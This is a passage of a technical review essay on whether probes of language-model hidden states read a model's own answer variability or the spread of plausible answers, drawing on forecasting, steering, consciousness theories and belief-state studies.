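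Zur and colleagues also held out token positions rather than whole questions, so the test data are not fully independent of the training data. Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of the preceding text, and the outcome distribution often barely changes from one to the next. A probe could therefore do well by recognising which part of a trace a token comes from. This would help the Gemma probe too, so it does not explain the gap between the two probes, but it makes the loss of 0.11 weak evidence of how well the probe would do on a new question. An experiment on ten questions is also not enough to support the abstract's claim that models "implicitly represent the space of possible paths".

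*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) applies a related idea to errors. It trains one kind of probe on rollout rates, the share of continuations from a point in the reasoning that end in a correct answer. A rollout rate measures only the probability of a correct answer, so, as with P(IK), questions with equal rates can differ in how much their wrong answers vary.

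### Steering at different points of a trace

Zur and colleagues also studied how easily they could change the model's answer at different points. For a chosen answer A, they collected 500 runs that ended in A and 500 that ended in something else, and subtracted the average hidden states:

s = mean(h over runs ending in A) − mean(h over runs ending in another answer)

They picked the token position where this difference best separated held-out runs of the two kinds, with about 80% accuracy. Adding s to the hidden states during generation pushes the model towards A. They steered from each position of a base path, sampled ten continuations, and subtracted the probability of A without steering from the share that ended in A.

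Zur and colleagues asked Llama about a book that sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and what the profit or loss would be if it sold for 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3% profit, but Llama answered with a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the 114th token, where the model wrote "loss". The success of steering then fell to nearly zero, as did the probability of the correct answer without steering. Across positions, the correlation between these two quantities was 0.57, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four questions from three datasets was 0.64. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it commits to an answer.

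The experiment compared steering success with the probability of one particular answer, not with the entropy of the whole distribution. If a model is already certain of A, steering towards A can't raise its probability any further, so the relationship can't hold over the full range. Steering late in a trace also leaves fewer tokens in which to change the answer, and by then the text often contains a statement that the model would have to contradict. On each of the four questions, the most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten runs, which makes sharp shifts easier to find. The experiment shows that uncertainty and steerability move together in these cases, but not that the model uses any estimate of its own uncertainty.

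### Forecasting reruns from one finished trace

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, predict how fresh runs from the prompt would turn out. Their main target is rerun consistency, the probability that another run on the same prompt gives the same final answer. They ran the model ten times per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. If n runs gave a usable answer and c of them gave the same answer as run i, the label for run i is

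(c − 1) / (n − 1)

When seven of ten runs answer "true" and three answer "false", each "true" run gets a rerun consistency label of 6/9 ≈ 0.67 and each "false" run gets 2/9 ≈ 0.22. The label depends on the answer as well as the prompt, whereas semantic entropy would give all ten runs the same score of 0.61 nats. If a model is usually right, a forecaster could predict rerun consistency fairly well by detecting wrong answers, since few other runs would repeat them.

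The main model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with publicly released training data. The questions came from FEVEROUS (checking claims against Wikipedia evidence), RuleTaker (true-or-false logic puzzles) and TreeCut (maths word problems, some of them unanswerable). Every answer was a letter, a truth value, a number or the word "unknown", so simple text matching was enough to check whether two runs agreed. Levy and colleagues used 1,500 prompts from each dataset and gave the forecaster five runs per prompt as separate examples.

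The forecaster starts as a copy of OLMo and reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from one run. A small network called a head then combines the hidden states from all token positions into one score between 0 and 1. The head uses 12 learned vectors to determine which positions to draw on, then applies a multi-layer network. Training adjusts both the head and the whole copy of OLMo to reduce the squared error between the score and the label. The training data requires ten reruns per prompt, but scoring a new run takes only one additional pass, through the forecaster.

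Levy and colleagues evaluated the forecasts by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the predictions and the true values have the same rank order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. The table includes the main comparison and separate training runs with parts of the design removed, all for OLMo-3-7B-Think.

| Predictor | What it has to work with | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | Whole trace; copy of OLMo, retrained | 0.568 |
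| Same architecture, random starting weights | Whole trace; trained from scratch | 0.477 |
| Trained head on frozen OLMo | OLMo's own hidden states for the whole trace | 0.475 |
| Forecaster without reasoning or answer | Prompt only | 0.348 |
| Forecaster without reasoning | Prompt and answer | 0.316 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text of the whole trace, no training | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4 | Text of the whole trace, no training | 0.305 |
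| Probability OLMo gave its final answer | Final-answer tokens only | 0.129 |

The forecaster scored 0.571 in the main comparison, with a 95% interval from 0.476 to 0.657. It beat each of the two larger models by about 0.26, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. OLMo did poorly when Levy and colleagues asked it to predict its own rerun consistency from its trace, with correlations of −0.025 and 0.159 in two set-ups. On a second reasoning model, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.740, compared with 0.224 for GPT-5.4 and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.6.

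The scores behind these averages differ widely between question sets. On FEVEROUS, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the forecaster, at 0.607 against 0.580, and even the probability of the final answer reached 0.495. The forecaster's advantage came mostly from RuleTaker, where it scored 0.627 against 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude. On TreeCut it scored only 0.140, still ahead of the other two. Its lead over Claude is also smaller under Pearson correlation, which uses the actual values instead of their ranks, at 0.667 against 0.537.

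GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are far more capable than OLMo and should be better at finding its mistakes. Their low scores on RuleTaker therefore suggest that spotting wrong answers does not explain most of the forecaster's success there. The forecaster presumably learned to recognize habits specific to OLMo, perhaps in the length of its reasoning or in how it expresses doubt, though Levy and colleagues did not identify them.

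The forecaster transferred poorly to unfamiliar questions. Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the question sets and tested it on the third, then tested it again after fine-tuning it on that third set for at most about 600 steps.

| Question set left out of training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 |

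A correlation of 0.005 on RuleTaker is no better than guessing. Even within FEVEROUS, a forecaster trained on the other kinds of claim reached a correlation of only 0.311 on numerical ones, although GPT-5.4 and Claude did worse, at 0.223 and 0.173. Fine-tuning requires repeated runs of the reasoning model on the new kind of question, so the method saves compute only where a user will ask many similar questions.

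### What comes from the model's states and what from the text

Only some of these results concern information in the reasoning model's own hidden states. The full forecaster starts from OLMo's weights, but training changes them, as it did for P(IK). Its score therefore measures what a new model can learn from OLMo's traces.

The head on frozen OLMo is closer to a probe, because OLMo's weights stay fixed and the head can use only OLMo's hidden states for the trace. But it is much more powerful than a linear probe, because the first layer of its multi-layer network alone has about 50 million weights and it can combine evidence from thousands of token positions. A correlation of 0.475 shows that the information is recoverable from OLMo's states, but not that it lies along one direction in any of them.

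The copy with random starting weights has no access to OLMo's hidden states. It learns from the text of 3,825 prompts and their traces, and it does as well as the head on the frozen model, so the frozen result alone can't show that OLMo's states hold anything that the text lacks. Levy and colleagues trained each version only once, so they treat these comparisons as descriptive. The difference between 0.475 and 0.477 is too small to matter, and the full forecaster's lead over both is less certain than it may look in the table.

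The pattern differs for counterfactual sensitivity, which is how much removing one part of the prompt would lower the probability of the answer. The full forecaster reached 0.723, the randomly initialised copy 0.534, and a head on frozen OLMo 0.245. That head scored each token separately, which may have limited its performance.

Zur and colleagues give more direct evidence that the hidden states themselves contain information about variability, because they used linear probes and compared them with probes on another model given the same text. But they used ten questions and one small model, and they predicted variability among continuations from points within a trace, not across fresh runs. Nobody has yet combined this comparison with data on Levy and colleagues' scale, which would mean training identical heads on the frozen states of OLMo and of an equally capable model given OLMo's traces.

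### Uncertainty along the trace as a sign of errors

Several groups track uncertainty through a reasoning trace without resampling. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) compute three measures at every token: the entropy of the next-token probabilities, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and p(1 − p), which is largest when the chosen token's probability p is one half. They calculate each measure for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves per trace. They summarise each curve by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line.

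A logistic regression on the resulting 30 numbers predicted whether the final answer was correct. Across five models, its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K and from 0.519 to 0.799 on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. With only the first 300 tokens, it reached 0.801 on GSM8K. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Grünefeld and colleagues generated one greedy trace per question, so their results are about errors rather than variation between runs. Next-token entropy also reflects differences in wording, which semantic entropy was designed to ignore.

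A reasoning model can be uncertain while it reasons but show little uncertainty at its answer. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) examines models that answer questions about images. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, entropy at the answer token detected errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.492), while entropy over the preceding reasoning reached 0.647. The model had usually settled on its answer before writing it. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, entropy at the answer was still informative (0.716), though entropy over the reasoning was slightly better (0.759).

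Interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer immediately takes less compute than resampling. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares these forced answers with probes that use attention to combine hidden states across the trace. When the two disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's traces on general-knowledge questions, the forced answers were right more often, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning went on. For GPT-OSS, the probes did better. Unlike forced answers, resampling also captures answers that the model has not yet reached but often would if it continued.

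### Forecasting the spread before the answer begins

The methods above work on reasoning that the model has already written, which is too late for a system that must decide whether to start a long run. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, try to forecast the spread of answers from the prompt alone. To avoid having to group answers by meaning, they average the hidden states at one layer over all of an answer's tokens, which gives one vector per run. They then train networks to predict how these vectors will be distributed over repeated runs, using the model's hidden states from processing the prompt.

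The main experiment compared two networks, using Qwen3.5-9B and 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with four answers to each prompt. One network predicts a bell-shaped distribution whose average and spread can differ between prompts. The other, a flow model, learns to turn random noise into plausible answer vectors. On new prompts from the same source, the Spearman correlation between predicted and observed spread was 0.829 for the first network and 0.690 for the flow model. On two unfamiliar sets of prompts, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.68. Both networks ranked prompts well by spread but overestimated the variation by about 30% to 96% on average.

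These correlations are not comparable with those of Levy and colleagues, because the spread of averaged hidden states depends on wording, tone and length as well as meaning. An average over a long answer probably varies less than an average over a short one, so a network might predict this spread fairly well by recognising which prompts ask for long answers.

He and Jiralerspong also repeated the forecast using a different model's hidden states. With 100,000 training prompts each, a network using the older Qwen2.5-7B's states ranked the spread of Qwen3.5-9B's answers with a correlation of 0.770, compared with 0.825 for a network using Qwen3.5-9B's own states. Most of the predictable spread in this experiment can therefore be predicted from another model's hidden states, although the two models come from the same developer and may share training data.

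The method did much worse on Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The flow model reached 0.372 with Gemma's own states and 0.341 with Qwen2.5's. The bell-shaped version was near zero with both, because the selection procedure had picked a version that assigns the same spread to every prompt and so cannot rank prompts by spread. Yet the same networks predicted the average answer vector accurately, with an R² of 0.85 from Gemma's own states, which suggests that the average of a model's answers is easier to predict than their spread.

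*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe on the last token of the prompt begins to predict variability at an earlier layer for questions that need only recall than for questions that need reasoning. The researchers again took their labels from the semantic entropy of ten answers, but split the questions at the median for each model and task. In a first, coarse sweep over the layers, the probe began to predict variability 13.64 percentage points of depth earlier for recall questions, as hypothesized, but the 95% interval was wide, from 2.27 to 27.27.

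## The case that the probes read the model's own output distribution

Kossen and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that hidden states capture a model's own uncertainty over meanings. On this interpretation, the probed states are self-directed, meaning they are about the system's own states or outputs, rather than world-directed, meaning they are about the question or its subject matter.

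The argument starts from the label the probes are trained to predict, semantic entropy, which depends on the model and its sampling settings as well as the question. Llama-2-7B may give answers with different meanings to a question that Llama-3-70B answers the same way ten times out of ten. Correctness, by contrast, also depends on facts outside the model and on an answer key that may contain mistakes. This is why Kossen and colleagues call semantic uncertainty a "more model-internal characteristic".

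Kossen and colleagues found that high semantic entropy was easier to decode than correctness, and that semantic entropy probes carried over better to unfamiliar question sets. Both results fit the view that the probes read the model's own output distribution. The researchers suggest that the probes may detect something that happens inside the model whenever it fails to retrieve the relevant facts, which could look much the same on film questions as on biomedical ones, but they leave the details to future work.

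Two other findings support this interpretation. In the context experiment, the question stayed the same, but the probe's scores fell along with the model's variability. Zur and colleagues predicted a model's future answers slightly better from its own hidden states than from another model's.

### Why it matters for theories of consciousness

According to some theories, whether a system is conscious depends on whether it represents its own states. Higher-order theories start from the everyday idea that nobody has a conscious mental state without some awareness of having it. The philosopher David Rosenthal (2026) calls this the transitivity principle in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. In his version of the theory, this awareness is a separate thought that one is in the state. A perception of red is conscious when the perceiver also has a thought like "I am seeing red".

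That second thought is usually not conscious itself, because making it conscious would take a third thought about the second, and so on. Rosenthal therefore posits higher-order thoughts on theoretical grounds rather than from introspection. If higher-order states usually go unnoticed, asking a language model whether it has any would settle little, and probing its hidden states for them is a natural alternative. A state with the content "I am torn between several answers" would be a candidate.

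But Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, require that awareness of one's own state seem direct for the state to be conscious. Someone who learns of their own jealousy from a friend becomes aware of it, but the jealousy may still not be conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal also discuss a person who correctly thinks they are metabolizing bilirubin. This thought doesn't make the liver state conscious, perhaps because liver states cannot trigger awareness in the spontaneous way that perceptions can.

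Sampling variability may not be the kind of state that higher-order theories concern. Those theories are about awareness of states the subject is in, whereas sampling variability is how much answers would differ over many runs, most of which never take place. The closest fit would be a state about the model's current scores for the candidate answers, since those scores exist during a single run.

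Other higher-order theories require less than a full thought. In *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau presents his view as a version of the inner-sense theory, on which higher-order awareness resembles perception. As Weisberg and Rosenthal describe it, a higher-order mechanism separates real perceptions from noise in the sensory system and marks the real ones, which later processes can then use more freely. Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that a marker is enough to make a subject aware of a state, because it does not fully represent the state. They also find it unclear what evidence would decide whether the mechanism is only a pointer or has content. The same doubt applies to a direction in hidden-state space along which activations rise and fall with a model's variability.

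The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, gives the idea a mathematical form. His model has perceptual states W, such as a left-tilted or right-tilted pattern, and above them an awareness state A with two values, present and absent. Given sensory data X, the probability of each value is

P(A | X) ∝ P(A) Σ_W P(W | A) P(X | W)

The sum for "present" includes every perceptual state that counts as seeing something, while "absent" has only one state. In one of Fleming's simulations, each observation is a pair of numbers that average (1.5, 0.5) for one tilt, (0.5, 1.5) for the other and (0.5, 0.5) for no pattern, with a standard deviation of 1. If the observation is (1.5, 1.5), and the prior probabilities are even both for present versus absent and for left versus right, the probability that a pattern was present is 0.62, and left and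 right remain equally likely.

Semantic entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over candidate answers, so it is more like the uncertainty about tilt than the awareness state. Fleming treats these as separate levels, and in his simulations, confidence about the tilt still varied on trials that his model would probably class as unseen. So if hidden states encode the spread over answers, that is evidence about the lower level. To support the higher level, we would need to find a further state that the language model computes about the lower one.

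In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose deriving indicators from neuroscientific theories of consciousness and using them to adjust one's credence that a given AI system is conscious. One indicator from their earlier list is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Semantic entropy probes make a somewhat similar distinction, between questions a model answers consistently and questions it answers in varied ways. But the indicator requires a process within the system that makes the distinction, whereas the probes are classifiers that researchers fit afterwards.

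A related indicator, HOT-3, requires agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, with metacognitive monitoring that regulates the beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report evidence for it in language models. They claim only to have tested one indicator, not consciousness.

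Rosenthal would not accept every such test. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) represents higher-order theories by a type-2 AUROC, the chance that a system is more confident in a correct response than in an incorrect one. Rosenthal holds that higher-order awareness is "plainly different" from metacognition. People can be aware of a state without being able to assess it. They can also monitor thinking they are wholly unaware of, as when a solution comes to mind long after they stopped working on a problem. *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* uses metacognition to argue against the theories, claiming that experiments show awareness of mental states that do not become conscious.

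A representation of variability would therefore bear on consciousness only given several contested premises. A more basic question is whether the probes have found a representation about the model itself at all, which can be examined without taking a side on consciousness.

### Causes carry information about their effects

Suppose a casino wants to know how predictable its dice are. The staff roll each die ten times, compute the entropy of the results, and train a regression to predict that entropy from an X-ray of the die. This would probably work, given enough loaded dice, because an off-centre weight makes some faces come up more often.

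Suppose a regression predicts the spread of a die's rolls from an X-ray of the weight inside it. All the main evidence for the self-directed reading of the probes has a counterpart in this case. The label comes entirely from each die's own rolls. The regression predicts the spread of the rolls better than it predicts whether a roll wins a bet, since winning also depends on what the player bet on. It would also carry over to dice from another casino. Yet the weight carries information about the rolls because it helps cause them, and it does not represent them.

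Hidden states stand in a similar relation to answers. The prompt, the weights and the sampling settings fix the output distribution, and the hidden states are intermediate steps in the calculation. For a one-token answer, the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, h, completes the calculation apart from the settings. If uᵢ is the vector of output weights for token i, its probability is

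pᵢ = exp(uᵢ·h / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·h / T)

The hidden state h, the output weights and the temperature determine the entropy exactly, so h must contain the information needed to predict it, whether or not the model represents anything about itself.

The hidden state h does not include the sampling temperature T. If three candidate answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the same hidden state gives an entropy of 0.44 nats at a temperature of 0.5, 0.83 at 1 and 1.02 at 2, and under greedy decoding the answers do not vary at all. Kossen and colleagues took their hidden states from greedy runs, so their probe predicts how varied the answers would have been at a temperature of 1. The hidden state could therefore represent, at most, the spread of the model's scores or its variability at some standard setting.

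The causal argument still leaves some room for the self-directed reading, because it guarantees that the information is in the hidden state but not that a linear probe can find it. For a yes/no question with a one-token answer, let d be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Entropy is highest when d is zero and falls as d moves away in either direction. A linear probe that used only d would rank an undecided case between a confident "yes" and a confident "no", when it should rank it above both. The probe can succeed only if some other direction in the hidden state correlates with being undecided, whichever answer is ahead.

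The guarantee is also weaker for long answers, where the variation may come several tokens after the start. Those later tokens depend on hidden states from many layers and positions. The states at the last prompt token are still among the causes of the answer, but it did not follow that a linear probe could predict the variation from this position alone, as Kossen and colleagues found for one-sentence answers.

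These points show that probe results add to the causal argument, but not what the readable direction represents. It could correlate with the form of the question or the obscurity of its subject, as the yes/no questions in BioASQ illustrate.

Taking the labels directly from a model's activations does not solve the problem. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's hidden states. After seeing labelled examples, the model could classify new sentences, which they took as evidence of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used linear probes to predict groups of this kind from the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer processes them. The probes matched or beat the model, which suggests that the model could have succeeded without access to its hidden states.

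Singh and colleagues found the same in the study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. In that study, a model had to predict how strongly its internal processing favoured a remembered fact or a contradicting claim in the prompt, choosing from three classes. On the two versions of the task for Llama-3-70B, probes that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", had accuracies of 0.50 and 0.55, compared with 0.46 and 0.54 for the model itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels reflect simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

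Semantic entropy labels have the same problem because they come from sampled answers, which are one step further from the hidden states. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that one state is not about another merely because the two covary. A sentiment classifier also reads hidden states, but nobody takes its success to show that the model is introspecting on its representations of sentiment.

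### Four conditions for self-directed content

Philosophers disagree about what gives a state its content. As Singh and colleagues summarise the debate, content might depend on the information a state carries, its function, its structural correspondence to what it represents, the use that later processes make of it, or some combination. They cite Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea. Explaining how a representation can be mistaken is a long-standing concern in this literature, and Dretske's 1986 paper is titled "Misrepresentation". Four conditions for self-directed content follow fairly naturally:

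1. **Tracking.** The state changes with the model's sampling variability.
2. **Specificity.** It follows the model's variability even where that comes apart from the difficulty of the question.
3. **Use.** Later processing uses the state as information about the model's variability.
4. **Error.** The state can be wrong about the model's variability.

Nobody has shown that all four conditions are necessary, and an account based on information alone might require little more than tracking. But a state that fails the last three is hard to distinguish from the weight in a loaded die.

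The probes do reasonably well on tracking, since the hidden states change with semantic entropy on four sets of factual questions. If the state is about variability in general, it should also track variability on other kinds of prompt, such as requests for a story or advice, where answers vary for reasons that have little to do with missing knowledge. Singh and colleagues similarly require that a representation of "my processing is abnormal" respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality.

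Specificity means separating what a state represents from the cue that activates it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model whose hidden states researchers have altered by adding a vector. Suppose the alteration increases the norm of the hidden states, and an unusually large norm makes the model write "my activations were altered". The reports would be reliable, but the mechanism would be responding to the norm rather than to the alteration itself. Researchers could check for this by testing unaltered hidden states with large norms, and alterations that leave the norm unchanged.

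A probe that seems to predict variability may instead be tracking question difficulty. A model may give the same wrong answer to a hard question every time, and many different good answers when asked to name a fruit. A state that tracks variability specifically should be low in the first case and high in the second. Questions on which the model either knows the answer or guesses at random cannot distinguish variability from difficulty, because both rise together.

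To meet the use condition, a model would have to do something like write "I'm not sure", look the matter up or decline to answer because a state indicates that its answers would vary widely. The output layer does use the last hidden state to score possible next words, but it could do so without anything that indicates how varied the answers would be. Changing the state and observing a change in the answers would not be enough to meet the condition either. Singh and colleagues accept that such experiments show a state has effects, but deny that they show introspective access to it.

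They compare the difference to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. Ramsey's "job description challenge" rests on a similar idea. The challenge is to show what we explain by calling a state a representation that we don't explain by calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. A bimetallic strip bends as the temperature changes, but calling it a representation of temperature adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

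### Why a probe's error is not the model's error

A probe's mistakes don't show that the model is wrong about itself, so they don't meet the error condition. Suppose a probe gives a question a score of 0.9 and the model then gives the same answer on every run. The score is wrong, but the model never computed it. It comes from multiplying the hidden state by weights that researchers fitted. A probe trained on different questions might give the same hidden state a score of 0.2. If these scores were the model's own judgments, a single state would be both right and wrong about the same question.

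Other errors come from the labels, which depend on the threshold between high and low and on which ten answers the model happened to give. Moving the threshold can turn a correct prediction into a mistake even though the model has not changed.

For a one-token answer, the last layer's hidden state h determines the model's output probabilities at the chosen temperature. A map can be wrong about a coastline because the coastline doesn't depend on the map, but h can't be wrong about these probabilities because changing h would change them too.

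A model can be wrong about its own variability only if it has a state that indicates variability and can fail to match whatever produces that variability. Suppose a feature in a model's hidden states makes it hedge, and researchers find the feature active on the sotorasib question even though the model answers KRAS G12C on every run. That could be the model's own error, with no probe involved. The researchers would still have to show that the feature indicates variability, because the hedging may instead reflect reasonable uncertainty about whether the answer is true.

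Higher-order theories of consciousness involve a similar separation. Weisberg and Rosenthal consider a person who represents herself as seeing red when she is seeing green, and another who does so when she is in no visual state at all. Critics think the second case makes such theories incoherent, because it seems to involve a conscious state that does not exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that what matters is how things seem to the person, which depends on how she represents herself.

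They also cite change blindness, in which people fail to notice a change in an object. Someone can be aware of seeing the object's old feature while their visual system is registering the new one. Rosenthal points out that higher-order theories do not predict such errors, and that a theorist could stipulate that they never happen. The error condition can allow for this because it requires only that the state and its subject be distinct enough for a mistake to make sense, not that mistakes be common.

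### Whether a dispositional or implicit representation needs less

A defender of the self-directed reading can object that the conditions are too demanding. Peter Carruthers, whose views Weisberg and Rosenthal discuss, holds a dispositional version of higher-order theory, in which a perception is conscious if a system for attributing mental states can access it, even if that system never forms a thought about it. Carruthers argues that the perception already contains all the detail, so copying it at a higher level would be pointless and might overload the mind.

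The argument carries over well to language models. The hidden states and the sampling settings together already determine the spread of answers, so a separate record of that spread would duplicate what later layers could compute when needed. The probe results also suggest that later layers have access to this information. Units in a model's layers compute weighted sums of the hidden state much as a linear probe does, so if a probe can read variability from one layer, a later layer probably could too.

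Weisberg and Rosenthal object that being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it, and they find it hard to understand how a mere disposition could make anyone aware of anything. They also ask which dispositions count. People can usually become aware of the feeling in their left foot if someone mentions it, but the feeling doesn't seem to have been conscious all along. Models raise a similar difficulty because researchers can decode many properties from hidden states. A dispositional account needs a criterion for which of these properties the model represents as its own.

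Carruthers's account requires a disposition to form a higher-order thought, so the model must contain a system that can form one. The fact that a researcher's classifier can read a state does not show that it does. The dispositional view relaxes the use condition from actual to possible use, but it still requires specificity. A state that could support only the judgment "this question is hard" would not give the model a disposition to represent its own variability.

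In the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's self-representational theory, higher-order awareness is part of the conscious state itself. Similarly, a single hidden state in a language model could carry both the scores for the answers and a representation of how spread out they are. But Rosenthal argues that Kriegel's single state still has two parts, the awareness and the rest. If the same is true of a hidden state, the four conditions apply to whichever part is supposed to represent the spread.

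The least demanding reply is that a hidden state implicitly represents the model's variability because the variability follows from it. "Represents" is sometimes used this loosely, but in that sense the hidden state also represents the probability that the answer's first word has more than four letters, and the weight in a loaded die represents the spread of its rolls. For one-token answers, this kind of representation follows from the softmax formula, so no probe is needed to establish it.

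## The case that they read the spread of plausible answers in the world

On the world-directed reading, a language model's hidden states represent how many answers to a question are reasonable given the evidence, and the model's answers vary because it samples from whatever those states make likely. The states are like a bookmaker's notes on how likely each horse is to win a race. If he sets his odds from the notes, anyone who read them could predict how evenly he would spread the odds, even though the notes are about the horses.

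This reading fits some results that are hard to explain on the self-directed reading. Zur and colleagues found that Gemma's hidden states predicted Llama's future answers almost as well as Llama's own did, and He and Jiralerspong got a similar result with two Qwen models. We would expect this if both models represent the question. The context experiment fits too, since the added passage settled the question for any reader. The main argument for this reading, though, comes from how language models learn.

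### Why pretraining makes the two quantities coincide

In pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token. Let P\*(x | c) be the probability that token x follows context c in text of this kind, and P(x | c) the probability the model gives it. The loss on a token is −ln P(x | c), so the expected loss after context c is

−Σₓ P\*(x | c) ln P(x | c) = H(P\*) + KL(P\* ‖ P)

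H(P\*) is the entropy of the text distribution, which does not depend on the model. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training can therefore reduce the expected loss only by bringing the model's distribution closer to the text's.

Pretraining penalises a model for varying too little as well as for varying too much. Suppose 70% of texts continue a sentence in one way and 30% in another. A model that assigns these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61 nats, which equals the entropy of the distribution and is the lowest possible. The loss rises to 0.76 if the model assigns 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0.69 if it assigns 0.5 to each.

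If a model matched the distribution of its training text exactly at every token, sampling from it at a temperature of 1 would produce each answer as often as the text does. Its semantic entropy would then equal that of the answers people write after the same question. No real model matches the text exactly, and later training to follow instructions optimizes for other goals.

A weaker version of the argument applies to models that cannot store everything. If several contexts lead to the same final hidden state h, the model must make the same prediction for all of them. The expected loss over those contexts splits as before, with P\*(x | h), the average of their text distributions, in place of P\*(x | c). Suppose a model was trained on text about hundreds of small towns but did not store which mayor belongs to which, and a quarter of the mayors were called Hans. Its loss on questions about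 these mayors is lowest if it gives Hans a probability of a quarter. To predict well, the model needs a state that summarises which answers are likely given what it has retained, and the variability of its own answers follows from that summary.

The argument concerns what people write, so a misconception that most writers repeat counts as a likely answer. It also leaves open whether anything in the hidden states encodes the number of likely answers, because a model could hold a score for each answer and nothing else. If pretraining makes the model's own variability match the spread of plausible answers, a probe that predicts one will usually predict the other. This would make the world-directed reading plausible but hard to test.

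### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, to make a precise prediction about what such a summary contains. They assume that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that emits a token each time it moves from one hidden state to another. A good predictor doesn't see these states, so it has to keep track of how probable each one is given the tokens so far. Shai and colleagues call this probability distribution the belief state.

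If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Entry i, j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process moves from state i to state j while emitting x. The denominator is the overall probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One of their examples is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random bit". An observer who starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle should update its beliefs about the current state as follows.

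| Tokens seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random bit | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either "1 0" or "1 1 0 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. After "1 0", the next token is already determined, but the observer doesn't have enough evidence to tell which it is. After "1 1 0 1", the observer knows the exact state of the process, but the next token is random. The two contexts therefore have different belief states but the same next-token probabilities.

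Keeping this distinction helps a model trained only to predict the next token, because the distinction affects later tokens. If the next token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the "1 0" case and 0 in the "1 1 0 1" case. More generally, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that the probability of any future sequence is a linear function of the belief state, so contexts with nearby belief states must give similar probabilities to future sequences. A belief state therefore determines the distribution over whole answers, including how much they vary.

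Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from such processes and used linear regression to predict the belief states from the transformers' hidden states. For a process with three hidden states and three tokens, the ideal belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The regression, fitted on 20% of the data and tested on the rest, recovered this fractal from the transformer's hidden states, which had 64 numbers each. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre.

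Their other main process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. The transformer still represented these states differently, which would be unnecessary if it represented only those probabilities. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) and only loosely matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). This information was spread over several layers, and a regression on any single layer could not recover it.

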